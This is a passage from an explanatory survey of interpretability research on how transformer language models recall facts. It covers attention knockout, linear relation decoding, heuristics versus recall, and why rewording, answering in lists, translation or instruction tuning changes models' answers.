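In both models, the rate at the last subject position rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. In the middle and upper layers, it was well above the rates at the first subject position, the position after the subject and the last position. Little of this came directly from the name, since averaging the embeddings of a name's tokens gave a rate of only 4.1 percent in GPT-2 XL and 11.5 percent in GPT-J.

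The attributes rate, like the objects rate that Choe and colleagues used, measures association, not knowledge of a fact. Any uncommon word from a passage about the subject counts, and the sets contained over 1,000 tokens on average. The rate is still far above chance. Both models have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, so 50 tokens picked at random would score around 2 percent.

Geva and colleagues then looked for the components that add these attributes. They set the MLP outputs at the last subject position to zero in ten consecutive layers of GPT-2 XL and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Removing early MLP outputs lowered the rate by about 88 percent, while removing attention outputs in the same way lowered it by less than 30 percent. GPT-J showed a similar pattern, but Choe and colleagues later found that early attention matters more in Qwen models.

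### Step 2: relation information reaches the last position

Only attention moves information between positions, so Geva and colleagues could test which transfers matter by blocking them. Their method, attention knockout, sets the attention score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. They blocked the last position from attending to the subject's tokens, or to the other tokens of the prompt, in 9 neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL or 5 of GPT-J, and measured how far the answer's probability fell.

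Blocking the non-subject tokens lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent at the most sensitive layers. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered it by up to 60 percent, and the most sensitive layers came later. This order held even in prompts where the relation words came before the subject, such as "The headquarter of WWE is in". The models therefore seem to collect information about the relation first and the subject afterwards.

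Part of these effects is unrelated to facts, because blocking attention to the first token of a prompt harms predictions in GPT-style models whatever that token is. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60 to 40 percent, but the two peaks remained in the same order.

They also tested which of the subject's tokens the last position depends on by leaving only one open at a time in GPT-2 XL. When the last subject position stayed open, the prediction usually stayed the same. When they blocked that position as well, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50 to 100 percent. Exceptions like "Windows Media Player", where causal tracing pointed to the first word, therefore seem to be a minority.

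An attention knockout shows that the model needs a transfer, but not what the transfer contains. The earlier peak is interpreted as relation information because everything in the prompts except the subject expresses the relation. As in the severing experiments, information can get around a block through attention in another layer, so Geva and colleagues blocked several layers together. In GPT-2 XL, blocking the non-subject tokens in a single layer made no significant difference.

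### Step 3: attention extracts the requested attribute

By the middle layers, the state at "Music" has many attributes and the state at "by" has information about the relation. Geva and colleagues proposed that attention then copies the requested attribute to the last position. To test this, they projected each layer's attention output at the last position onto the vocabulary. If its top token is the token that the model finally predicts, they count an extraction event:

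extraction event at layer l: top token of E·a(l) = the model's final answer

The extraction rate of a layer is the share of prompts with an extraction event at that layer. The same definition applies to MLP outputs, with f(l) in place of a(l). The share of prompts with an event in at least one layer is at least as high as the rate for any single layer. Suppose the attention output of layer 30 ranks the final answer first on four of ten prompts, and three more prompts have an event only in other layers. The extraction rate of layer 30 is then 40 percent, and the share of prompts with an event in at least one layer is 70 percent.

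In GPT-2 XL, 68.2 percent of prompts had an attention extraction event in at least one layer, and 31.3 percent had an MLP extraction event. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7 and 41 percent. The attention events occurred mostly in the upper layers, where blocking attention to the subject had also harmed predictions the most.

Attention does more than pass on the subject's top-ranked token. When an extraction event occurred in GPT-2 XL, the answer ranked first in the attention output, though its average rank in the projected state of the subject was about 1,000.

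Extraction also depends on enrichment. Geva and colleagues fed the attention of later layers the subject's hidden states from an early layer instead of the current ones. For example, attention at layer 30 might receive the state at "Music" from layer 1. This lowered the extraction rate by up to 50 percent. Doing the same at non-subject positions had a weaker effect, so the relation words seem to need less processing. They still need some, since the extraction rate was 0.05 with raw embeddings at those positions and 0.59 with the states from layer 1.

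Blocking attention to the subject reduced the share of GPT-2 XL prompts with an extraction event from 68.2 to 30.2 percent. In that 30.2 percent, attention still ranked the answer first. Information about the subject may have reached the last position through the relation words. The relation alone may also make some answers likely, as the additive account below suggests.

Some attention heads appear to hold facts in their own weights. Geva and colleagues combined a head's weight matrices with the embedding matrix to estimate which tokens the head promotes when it attends to a given token. One head linked "iPod" to "Apple". They found a head that linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer in 30.2 percent of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J. This is evidence against the view that only MLPs store facts, but the estimate uses raw token embeddings, whereas the head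 receives an enriched state. Some links may also be guesses based on the form of a name, such as one head's link from "van", in the name of the theologian Philippus van Limborch, to "Amsterdam".

### How several components add up to one answer

In the three-step account, the relation selects one attribute from the subject's state. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found less selection than this. They argue that several groups of components each raise the scores of many candidate answers, and that the right answer scores highest because every group raises its score.

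They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 106 prompts on ten relations. One prompt was "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". A head's output is a weighted sum over token positions, so its contribution to the score of "Italy" can be split into a part from "The Colosseum" and a part from "is in the country of". Chughtai and colleagues averaged these parts over all prompts for a relation and sorted the heads by the ratio between them:

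- Subject heads get more than ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. They promote facts about the subject, often including irrelevant ones. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises "basketball".
- Relation heads get more than ten times as much from the relation as from the subject. They raise many possible answers, such as a range of countries, without favouring the right one.
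- Mixed heads get a substantial part from both. They raise many possible answers and also favour the right one.

The MLP layers at the last position behave much like relation heads, raising a whole class of possible answers. An invented example with two of these groups shows how the sum can be right when each part is wrong:

| Added to the score of | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
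| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The subject heads alone would put Rome first, and the relation heads alone would put Spain first. Together they put Italy first because it is both a fact about the Colosseum and a country. The real model's ranking for this prompt is consistent with this, with "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third.

The same thing can happen inside a single mixed head. On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one head in layer 22 added 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball" from the relation words. It added the most to "basketball" from the subject's name, 0.40, so "basketball" finished ahead of "games" by 1.43 to 1.35.

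All four groups contributed on a similar scale. Subject heads supplied 18 percent of the right answer's score, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and MLP layers 30 percent. These shares leave out several components that lowered the score.

Chughtai and colleagues tested whether the model needs each group by removing the group's direct contribution to the final scores. They left its effect on later components in place, because later components often compensate when a head is removed completely. The model's loss, which is higher when the right answer is less probable, rose for every relation they report, whichever group's contribution they removed. For "is in the country of", the baseline loss of 0.51 corresponds to a typical probability of about 60 percent for the right answer. That probability would be about 17 percent without the subject heads' contribution and under 2 percent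 without the relation heads'. The relative importance of the groups varied a lot between relations. For "plays the sport of", removing the subject heads' contribution raised the loss by only 17 percent, while removing the MLP layers' contribution raised it by 483 percent.

Chughtai and colleagues tested whether relation heads ignore the subject by replacing the outputs of the five most important ones with the outputs the same heads produced on a prompt about a different subject. Performance did not fall on average for sports, and it fell slightly on one of two measures for countries.

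These results change the second and third steps of the account by Geva and colleagues. Relation information helps the last position find the right attribute in the subject's state, but it also raises candidate answers' scores directly, through relation heads and MLPs. Most subject heads promote the same facts whatever the relation. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful whose attention to the subject changed with the relation in an understandable way, all of them involving countries. Much of the selection therefore happens when the model adds up the scores.

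The evidence for the additive account is narrower than the evidence for the three-step one. The prompts had clear-cut answers, mostly common words such as sports and countries, and the ten-to-one boundary between types of head is somewhat arbitrary. All three types also appeared in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b. In Pythia-6.9b, however, some relation heads favoured the right answer because earlier attention had already copied information about the subject to the relation words. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked that attention, one of these heads raised the scores of the same sports for every player.

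They did not test rewordings, but their account suggests one way a rewording could affect the answer. In the invented example, if different relation words reduced the relation heads' contributions to a tenth, Rome would score 2.32 and Italy 2.15, even though the subject heads' contributions had not changed.

### When extraction is close to a linear map

Getting from the subject's state to the answer involves many layers of nonlinear computation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for some relations a much simpler calculation gives nearly the same result:

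o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the hidden state at the last subject position after an early or middle layer, and o is the state at the last position after the final layer. The matrix W and the vector b are fixed for each relation, so the same W and b turn the state for France into one that predicts "Paris" and the state for Japan into one that predicts "Tokyo". W alone underestimates how much o changes, and the number β, 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for this.

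Hernandez and colleagues derived W from the model itself by calculating, for each of eight example subjects, how o changes when s changes slightly. Each calculation gives a matrix called the Jacobian, and W is the average of these eight matrices. They tested the map on other subjects for which the model had answered correctly. The map's faithfulness is the share of subjects for which its top token matches the model's.

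They also tested whether changing s in the direction that the map indicates would change the model's answer. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". To get "guitar" instead, they took the output state o′ for the guitarist Cat Stevens and calculated

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

where W† is an approximate inverse of W. They added Δs to the state for Miles Davis and let the model continue. The edit succeeds if the new answer becomes the model's top prediction. The results for GPT-J varied greatly between relations:

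| Relation | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% |
| Country's capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Sport a person plays | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Landmark's country | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person's mother | 962 | 14% | 39% |
| Person's father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

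Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, including word forms and stereotypes as well as facts, and faithfulness exceeded 60 percent for almost half of them. It was much lower when they applied the method to the subject's raw embedding, which supports the claim that enrichment comes first.

The linear map fails most clearly when the answer is the name of a person or company. GPT-J itself correctly named the chief executives of dozens of companies, so the failure comes from the linear approximation rather than the model's recall. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that such relations have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in one layer, and that it instead uses a more complicated method spread over several layers.

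Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same contrast in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, with faithfulness of 87.5 percent for capitals and 7.5 percent for fathers. They propose a different explanation, that linear decoding works when the answer is already prominent in the subject's state. To measure prominence, they built a linear readout for each type of subject, such as countries or people, without using any relation. They built it from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with the subject's name in the braces, and checked how highly it ranked the model's answers to questions about particular relations. Across 28 relations, the rankings had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, where 1 would mean both put the relations in the same order.

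On this view, the map fails for fathers largely because a person's name rarely brings up their father. The evidence is correlational, and prominence is not the whole explanation, because faithfulness for fathers, mothers and chief executives was even lower than predicted from the readout. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to choose among hundreds of answers, each correct for about one subject.

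Rohweder and colleagues also split each linear map into a constant part, which is the same for every subject, and a part that depends on the subject. The map is the sum of the two, which resembles the additive account. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the map for capitals gave the right capital 12 times. When they replaced this map's subject-dependent part with the one from the largest-city map, it still gave the right capital 12 times. The constant part alone never gave the right capital. The constant part therefore seems to supply the relation and the subject-dependent part the country, with their sum giving the answer. The experiment recombines approximations of the model, so it does not show that the model itself does the same addition.

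In the original study, the wording of the relation had little effect on faithfulness, which stayed between 84 and 87 percent for four ways of asking GPT-J for a capital. But Hernandez and colleagues calculated a new map for each wording, so this does not show that one map works for all of them. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) used a different test that avoids the Jacobian approximation. It found that linearity in four datasets varied between models and layers, and that the effect of rewording the relation also varied.

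A linear map can also recover a fact from the subject's hidden state when the model fails to state it. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that twice repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", before asking for the capital. They used only facts that GPT-J got right without the distraction. With the distraction, it ranked the right answer first 2 percent of the time. When they applied the relation's linear map to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, the right answer came first 54 percent of the time.

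### What vocabulary projection can miss

The attributes rate and the extraction rate both depend on vocabulary projection, which is least reliable in the early layers. Some of the rise in the attributes rate could therefore come from states becoming easier to project rather than from new information about the subject. Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole trend, because the rate kept rising in the last few layers, where projection works better.

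The answer's average rank of about 1,000 at extraction events also means it was often outside the 50 tokens that the attributes rate counts. A model could retrieve the right object despite a low attributes rate, or have a high rate made up of associations irrelevant to the question.

Rohweder and colleagues' results support this concern. In seven models, relations with a higher average attributes rate were not easier to decode linearly. The correlation was close to zero or negative in every model, and −0.40 in OLMo-3-7B. Many of these relations have different types of subject, so the rate could still be informative when the subjects stay the same. Projecting the subject's state directly worked better when they used the rank of the model's answer instead of counting associated words. In Qwen3 8B, that rank predicted linear decoding better than their own readout did.

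The extraction rate has a different limitation, because it counts a layer only if the answer ranks first in that layer's output. In the Colosseum example, neither group of heads ranks Italy first. If each group were a separate layer, there would be no extraction event, even though both layers helped produce the answer. This may explain some of the 31.8 percent of GPT-2 XL prompts without an attention extraction event.

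Most of these measurements also use only the first token of the answer. In the data that Rohweder and colleagues used, OLMo-3-7B answered "University" for 54 of 91 people when asked where they had studied. A readout that also gives "University" counts as a match, even though it does not identify the institution. The state may also contain many attributes that belong to a different person with a similar name. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which Rohweder and colleagues trace to the rabbi Henry Sobel.

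### Which steps have support from interventions

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed something inside the model and measured the effect on its answer. Attention knockout provides such evidence that information moves from the relation words and the subject to the last position. Ablations by Chughtai and colleagues provide it for the contributions of subject heads, relation heads, mixed heads and MLPs. Hernandez and colleagues showed that changing the subject's state in a direction taken from the linear map can change the object the model names.

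Two of the best-known results on enrichment are weaker in this respect, because the experiments intervene on the model but measure the result by projection. Geva and colleagues measured the attributes rate after zeroing the early MLP outputs, and the extraction rate after substituting early subject states. Their results show that early processing of the subject changes what later vectors project to, but not how often the model's answer changes. A difference in attributes rate between two models is therefore not enough to show that one of them recalls facts better. The severing experiment by Meng and colleagues provides some of the missing evidence, because it measured the probability of the answer.

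## Why can rewording a question change the answer?

If a model answers two wordings of a question differently, we can partly deduce where the cause lies without an experiment. A left-to-right model has identical hidden states at the subject when the text is the same up to that point, as with the two prompts about Adriaan Pauw. "Astrid Lindgren was born in" and "Astrid Lindgren is originally from", two prompts about the Swedish children's author, therefore get the same subject enrichment. If the model completes one prompt with "Sweden" and the other with "Denmark", the cause must come after the name. It could be in the states at the relation words, in what attention carries to the last position, or in what the layers do there.

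Enrichment can still affect how easily rewording changes the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the subject's attributes put Sweden ahead of Denmark by 3 points, and that changing the relation words shifts this gap by at most 1 point. The model then answers "Sweden" under every wording. If Sweden leads by only 0.5 points, some wordings can change the answer to Denmark. Weak enrichment could therefore explain why a model is less consistent on one fact than on another, but not why it succeeds under one of these two wordings and fails under the other.

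The deduction also holds only within a single model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a base model and its tuned version can have different states at "Lindgren" even when given the same text.

When the subject comes later in the sentence, the words before it can affect its hidden state. ParaRel's patterns for a person's field of work include "[X] works in the field of" and "The expertise of [X] is". With Marie Curie as the subject, the state at "Curie" in the second pattern can draw on the word "expertise", so enrichment may differ between the two patterns. Most ordinary questions also put words before the subject, and rewording the question can change them, as in "Where was Astrid Lindgren born?" and "In which country was Astrid Lindgren born?" Editing an instruction at the top of the prompt also changes the words before the name. The deduction therefore covers many benchmark patterns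 but few of the questions that people type. For those questions, all three steps of recall could contribute to a changed answer.

### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored that fact, or because her name looks Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) built PrISM, a set of prompts to tell such cases apart. They built it for GPT-2 XL and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA 2, using ParaRel patterns for seven relations and the three highest-ranked predictions for each prompt.

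They looked for three heuristics. To detect name bias, they had the model complete "[X] is a common name in the following country:" and checked whether its original prediction was among the top ten. To detect prompt bias, they replaced the name with "He" or "She" and checked whether the prediction remained likely. The third is overlap between the subject and the answer, as when GPT-2 XL completed "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell".

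| Scenario | How the prompts were chosen | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Well-known subject, correct prediction, same prediction under at least five wordings, no heuristic detected | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → Singapore |
| Heuristics | Invented subject, same prediction under at least five wordings, one kind of heuristic detected | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → Japan |
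| Guesswork | Little-known subject, prediction found under only one wording | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → Ohio |
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentence cut off where no name or number follows | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → the |

Causal tracing results differed between scenarios. Only exact recall showed the clear peak that Meng and colleagues had reported in the middle MLP layers at the last subject position. For guesswork and generic language modelling, late layers at the last position mattered most. For heuristics, no single position was decisive.

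In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to the subject lowered the prediction's probability by about 80 percent for exact recall, 40 percent for guesswork and only 7 percent for generic language modelling. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt lowered it less for exact recall (15 to 45 percent) than for guesswork (50 percent).

Blocking the subject had almost no average effect on predictions based on heuristics, but it clearly raised the probability of those based on prompt bias and slightly lowered the probability of those based on name bias. The small drop for name bias is odd, since the name is the model's only clue. Information about the name may have reached the last position through the relation words, and Saynova and colleagues say the weak effects need further analysis.

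These results qualify the earlier evidence on where recall happens. Causal tracing and the three-step account both drew on 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Saynova, Hagström and their co-authors found signs of a heuristic in 510 of them. Another test flagged 365 prompts, including some of the same ones, because their subjects were too obscure for the model to have memorised the fact. Only about 478 passed both tests.

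They also traced a set of prompts split about equally between exact recall, heuristics and guesswork. The averaged map looked much like the one from earlier work, even though two-thirds of the prompts were not exact recall. Averaging can therefore make the middle MLP layers at the subject seem decisive for correct answers in general, when they are decisive in only some cases.

Recall and guesswork may differ partly because the model is more confident in some predictions than others. Exact-recall predictions tend to have higher probabilities, and when Saynova and colleagues traced only low-probability predictions, the last position mattered more.

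Exact recall should survive rewording, because the subject's attributes stay available and any clear statement of the relation should select the right one. Predictions based on name bias should often survive, since the name stays the same, but those based on prompt bias should survive only when the new wording favours the same answer. Guesses should change easily, and generic language modelling involves no fact to preserve.

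PrISM does not test these expectations, because it sorted the prompts partly by whether predictions agreed across wordings. Exact recall and heuristics look stable because their predictions had to recur under at least five wordings, and guesses look unstable because theirs could not appear under more than one. The five-wording rule is also looser than ParaRel's measure of consistency, since a prediction that ranked third under five wordings would meet it even if the model's first choice was different each time.

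A model can give the same answer to different wordings of a question without having stored the fact. In the heuristics samples, GPT-2 XL repeated its predictions across wordings for many invented people, about whom it could not have memorised anything. If fine-tuning makes a model more consistent, it may therefore have improved recall or made the model rely more on names and stock phrases. Checking accuracy only partly separates these explanations, because a guess based on a name is often right.

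### The same question alone and in a list

People often ask for several facts at once, which changes much more than the relation words. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, compared asking for facts one at a time with asking for them together. They gave 16 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, 3,000 short questions on 600 topics and 600 long questions, each combining the five short ones on a topic. For example, a model might have to say when the First Punic War took place, once on its own and once in an answer about five aspects of the Punic Wars.

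Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers. Its grades matched a human annotator's on 92.0 percent of short answers and 94.8 percent of long ones.

For nearly every model, the short and long answers got the same grade on 73 to 78 percent of the facts. On the other 22 to 27 percent, the model was right in only one format, usually the short one. Two different wrong answers get the same grade, so the share of facts with different answers was probably higher.

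The agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, partly because some of it would occur by chance. Most models got 30 to 50 percent of the facts right. If a model got 40 percent right in each format, its results would agree for 0.4² + 0.6² = 52 percent of facts even if they were unrelated. Much of the agreement also came from facts that models got wrong in both formats. In every model, these outnumbered the facts it got right in both, by 1 to 51 percentage points. In a model with 75 percent agreement, a gap of 51 points means that 12 percent of facts were right in both formats and 63 percent were wrong in both.

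In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3 percent for the first fact requested to 30.1 percent for the fifth. Accuracy was also higher after a run of correct answers than after a run of errors. The fifth answer was right 57 percent of the time when the previous four were correct, while an answer that followed three wrong ones was right 24 percent of the time.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret these runs as momentum, in which each success or error makes another more likely. A simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern is that some topics are easier for the model than others. Half the topics came from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages in the sample and half from the least-viewed, so a model that has answered four questions correctly has probably been given a topic it usually gets right. Accuracy may also fall later in the list partly because the facts there are harder.

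In a long answer, however, earlier errors can cause later ones. When the model reaches the fifth fact, its input includes its previous four answers. These can change the context state (the hidden state immediately before an answer), even though they come after the question.

To see whether inconsistent answers use different parts of the model, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš examined four small Qwen models. They chose 60 facts per model, half of them right in both formats and half right in only one. For each answer token, they set the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time to zero and measured how far the token's score fell. They then collected the most important components until these recovered at least 90 percent of the original score. The overlap between the components used for the short and long answers is

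overlap = (components in both sets) / (components in either set)

The average overlap was 0.316 for facts answered correctly in both formats and 0.272 for facts answered correctly in only one. The difference was statistically significant but small, and two correct answers shared, on average, less than a third of their combined components.

A classifier using this and five other similarity measures told the two groups apart with 76 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. (The paper's abstract gives 78 percent.) The most useful measure was the similarity between the two answers' rankings of attention heads by importance. On its own, it did about as well as all six together.

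The classifier needs both answers, so it can detect inconsistency but not predict it. It also doesn't show that different components cause different answers. When a model is right in one format and wrong in the other, it produces different words, and different words may need different components. Comparing each inconsistent pair with two correct answers to different questions would help distinguish these explanations.

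### The same question in another language

Translation is a harder kind of rewording because it usually changes the subject's tokens too. "Canada" and "加拿大" may lead the model to the same fact, but their hidden states differ from the start, so the deduction about identical subject states doesn't apply and a difference can arise at any step.

Models often recall a fact in one language but not in another. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, found such failures with a 13-language benchmark of 10,000 facts about countries. This problem is separate from inconsistency between paraphrases within one language.

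Two studies from 2025 looked for the step that fails. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaMA2-7B in 12 languages and BLOOM-560M, a smaller model with more varied training languages, in 7. The questions covered 2,619 facts, and each question ended in a phrase that means "The answer is:".

Researchers compared the hidden states at the last position for prompts in different languages. In LLaMA2, prompts about different relations began to diverge at around layer 9, which suggests the model was processing the relation there. Prompts with the same relation but different objects diverged from layer 12, as the model began to extract the object. The states for the same fact in different languages remained similar up to layer 28, then separated as the model produced words in the language of the question. Projecting the middle and upper layers onto the vocabulary gave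 mostly English words in LLaMA2 and a mixture of languages in BLOOM.

The failures Wang and colleagues describe occur at this final switch of language. When they asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, "Ottawa" ranked first in the middle layers, but the model answered "多伦多" (Toronto). On average across the errors they studied, the right answer rose in the middle layers much as it did in successful cases, but a wrong answer in the target language overtook it near the end. They focused on questions the models answered correctly in English, so their sample leaves out facts a model couldn't recall in any language.

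They then replaced the last few layers with a linear map, using the method Hernandez and colleagues had developed for relations. They built one map per language from examples the model had answered correctly. Consistency here means the overlap between the facts the model answers correctly in two languages, so giving the same wrong answer in both does not count.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
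|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 71.5% | 76.1% | 70.4% | 75.5% |
| BLOOM-560M | 43.2% | 51.7% | 54.2% | 60.3% |

The gains are modest, and switching languages cannot explain all of them. LLaMA2's accuracy in English rose from 81.4 to 85.1 percent, even though its middle layers already favour English words, so it has little switching to do. BLOOM's accuracy in English rose by 11.4 points, more than its average gain. The linear map therefore seems to correct other late errors too.

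In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that most failures begin earlier. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on ten relations in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and it got only 21.3 percent of the answers right. In 21.7 percent of all its errors, including those on facts it also failed to give in English, the right English answer ranked first at layer 21 but the model failed to produce it in the target language. In the other 78.3 percent, the right English answer did not rank first at that layer.

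This division depends on which layer is examined. Lu and colleagues report that the right English answer ranked first in 22 to 25 percent of errors at each layer from 21 to 25, but in 51 percent at layer 26. They counted any projected token that formed part of the answer as a match, so some matches may be false. For about a quarter of the correct final answers, the right English answer did not rank first at layer 21. Either the model does not always go through English, or projection sometimes fails to detect it.

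Missing knowledge also explains some of the early failures, since the model got only 61 percent of the English prompts right. But even if every fact that failed in English also failed early in the other five languages, roughly a third of the early failures would still involve facts that the model could state in English.

For these cases, Lu, Zhang and their co-authors point to relation propagation, the second step of recall. At layer 16, an English word for the relation was the top-ranked word at the last position in 43.3 percent of English prompts and 32.7 percent of prompts in other languages. Part of this gap could arise because the test counts only English words, and the model may represent a French prompt's relation in a form closer to French.

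Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers identified the five attention heads that mattered most for each relation in English, then removed them while the model answered in other languages. This clearly harmed the correct answers but made almost no difference to the wrong ones, so the model seems to make little use of these heads when it answers incorrectly.

Lu, Zhang and their co-authors designed one intervention for each failure. The translation vector is the average hidden state on prompts that request a translation minus the average on recall prompts. They added it at the last position in a late layer. The recall vector is the average hidden state on prompts that begin with five solved examples, and they added it at layer 3. Neither vector is specific to a language or relation. Accuracy on facts held back for testing changed as follows:

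| Language | Original | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4% | 24.7% | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| Japanese | 6.5% | 19.5% | 31.5% | 33.9% |
| Korean | 10.5% | 24.2% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| French | 46.4% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| Spanish | 36.2% | 41.2% | 54.0% | 52.8% |
| English | 61.3% | 58.9% | 72.2% | 63.7% |

The recall vector raised accuracy more than the translation vector in every language except French, which supports the view that most of the recoverable errors arise before the model switches languages. The largest gains were in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where accuracy had been very low. Fine-tuning the model on similar facts and putting five solved examples in the prompt each gave higher overall accuracy than the vectors did.

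The two studies are compatible. A model can lose the answer while extracting it or while translating it, and the share of failures at each step depends on the model and on which errors one counts. Both studies used small open models, so the shares may differ in larger ones.

Rewording a question within English requires no switch of language, so only the earlier failure has a clear counterpart there. The recall vector also raised accuracy on the English prompts from 61.3 to 72.2 percent, so the model could produce more of these facts than it did when given the prompt alone. Lu and colleagues suggest that solved examples help mainly by making the task clear, and the recall vector may do the same. If so, some wordings could fail because they give the model too weak a signal about what to extract, even though it has stored the fact.

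## Does instruction tuning make models more consistent?

Instruction tuning might give a model a clearer signal about which attribute to extract, whatever the wording. To test whether tuned models are more consistent, Fierro and colleagues compared LLaMA-7b, a base model Meta released in 2023, with ten versions that another research group had tuned, each on a different instruction dataset. The group used the same training and format for all ten, so differences between the versions should come mainly from the data.

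### Why varied phrasings might teach consistency

An instruction dataset might contain the requests "Summarise this article" and "What are the main points here?", each paired with a short summary. Training adjusts the weights to make each response more probable after its request. An adjustment that depends on the exact words "Summarise this" helps with only the first request, while one that depends on the shared meaning helps with both. Over thousands of examples, training should therefore favour internal features that reflect what a request means.

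This argument is about varied instructions, whereas ParaRel varies the wording of the relation in a fact. An instruction dataset might not include the same birthplace question in two wordings. To improve on ParaRel, a model would have to generalize from varied instructions to varied statements of a relation.

### Ten tuned versions of LLaMA-7b

The datasets ranged from about 15,000 to 210,000 examples. The table gives consistency and accuracy in percent, and the accuracy spread on MMLU in percentage points.

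| Tuning data | Where the examples come from | ParaRel consistency | ParaRel accuracy | MMLU spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA-7b) | – | 81.9 | 71.8 | 1.6 |
| Unnatural Instructions | Generated by a language model | 84.8 | 72.2 | 0.7 |
| Alpaca | Generated by a language model | 84.5 | 72.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | Generated by GPT-4 | 84.5 | 73.2 | 0.3 |
| SuperNI | Human instructions for existing language tasks | 84.1 | 72.7 | 0.2 |
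| Baize | ChatGPT in conversation with itself | 83.8 | 71.6 | 0.5 |
| ShareGPT | Users' conversations with ChatGPT | 83.8 | 72.0 | 0.3 |
| Dolly | Employees of the company Databricks | 83.0 | 73.6 | 0.5 |
| Flan V2 | Human templates for existing datasets | 82.3 | 71.8 | 0.3 |
| CoT | Flan V2 examples with step-by-step reasoning | 81.9 | 70.5 | 0.7 |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 80.5 | 69.6 | 1.1 |

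Fierro and colleagues measured ParaRel consistency with three different prompts per model and averaged the results. The standard deviation across prompts was 1.4 points for LLaMA and 0.1 to 0.8 points for the tuned models. They therefore counted a tuned model's difference from LLaMA as meaningful only if it exceeded 1.4 points. By this rule, six of the ten tuned models improved, from Unnatural Instructions down to ShareGPT in the table. The other four did not clearly change. Open Assistant scored exactly 1.4 points below LLaMA, so its drop did not count as meaningful.

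The gains in consistency are small. LLaMA gave conflicting answers to 18.1 percent of pairs of wordings, and the most consistent tuned model to 15.2 percent, so tuning removed about a sixth of the disagreements at best. Accuracy changed by only −0.2 to +1.4 points in the six models that became more consistent, so they probably did not improve by learning many new facts.

The results do not fit the varied-phrasings argument especially well. Flan V2 words the same tasks in many different templates, but training on it raised ParaRel consistency by only 0.4 points. Five of the six datasets that produced a clear gain contain text written by a language model, and none of the four datasets without a clear gain do. The uniform style of that text might matter more than the variety of the requests, but ten models with one training run each are too few to establish this.

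On MMLU, every tuned model had a smaller spread than LLaMA. The test was mild, because two of its three instructions differ by only a few words and LLaMA's spread was just 1.6 points. Tuning also raised MMLU accuracy from 31.1 percent to between 33.6 and 45.3 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four options. Some of the improvement in both measures may come from the models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

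### T5 and Falcon

Fierro and colleagues repeated the tests on two other pairs of models, and the two pairs gave opposite results on ParaRel. T5-XL is a Google model that processes the prompt with one transformer and generates the answer with another. Its tuned version, FlanT5-XL, was more consistent (80.1 percent against 75.5) and more accurate (55.0 against 48.1). Falcon-7b is a left-to-right model like LLaMA. Its tuned version, Falcon-Instruct, was less consistent (72.2 percent against 76.2) and less accurate (55.0 against 63.5).

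The MMLU spread fell from 2.1 to 0.3 points in the T5 pair and stayed at 3.8 in the Falcon pair. Both Falcon models scored close to chance on MMLU, so their spread is weak evidence about knowledge. Fierro and colleagues suggest that their prompts may not have suited Falcon-Instruct.

### Consistency in classification tasks

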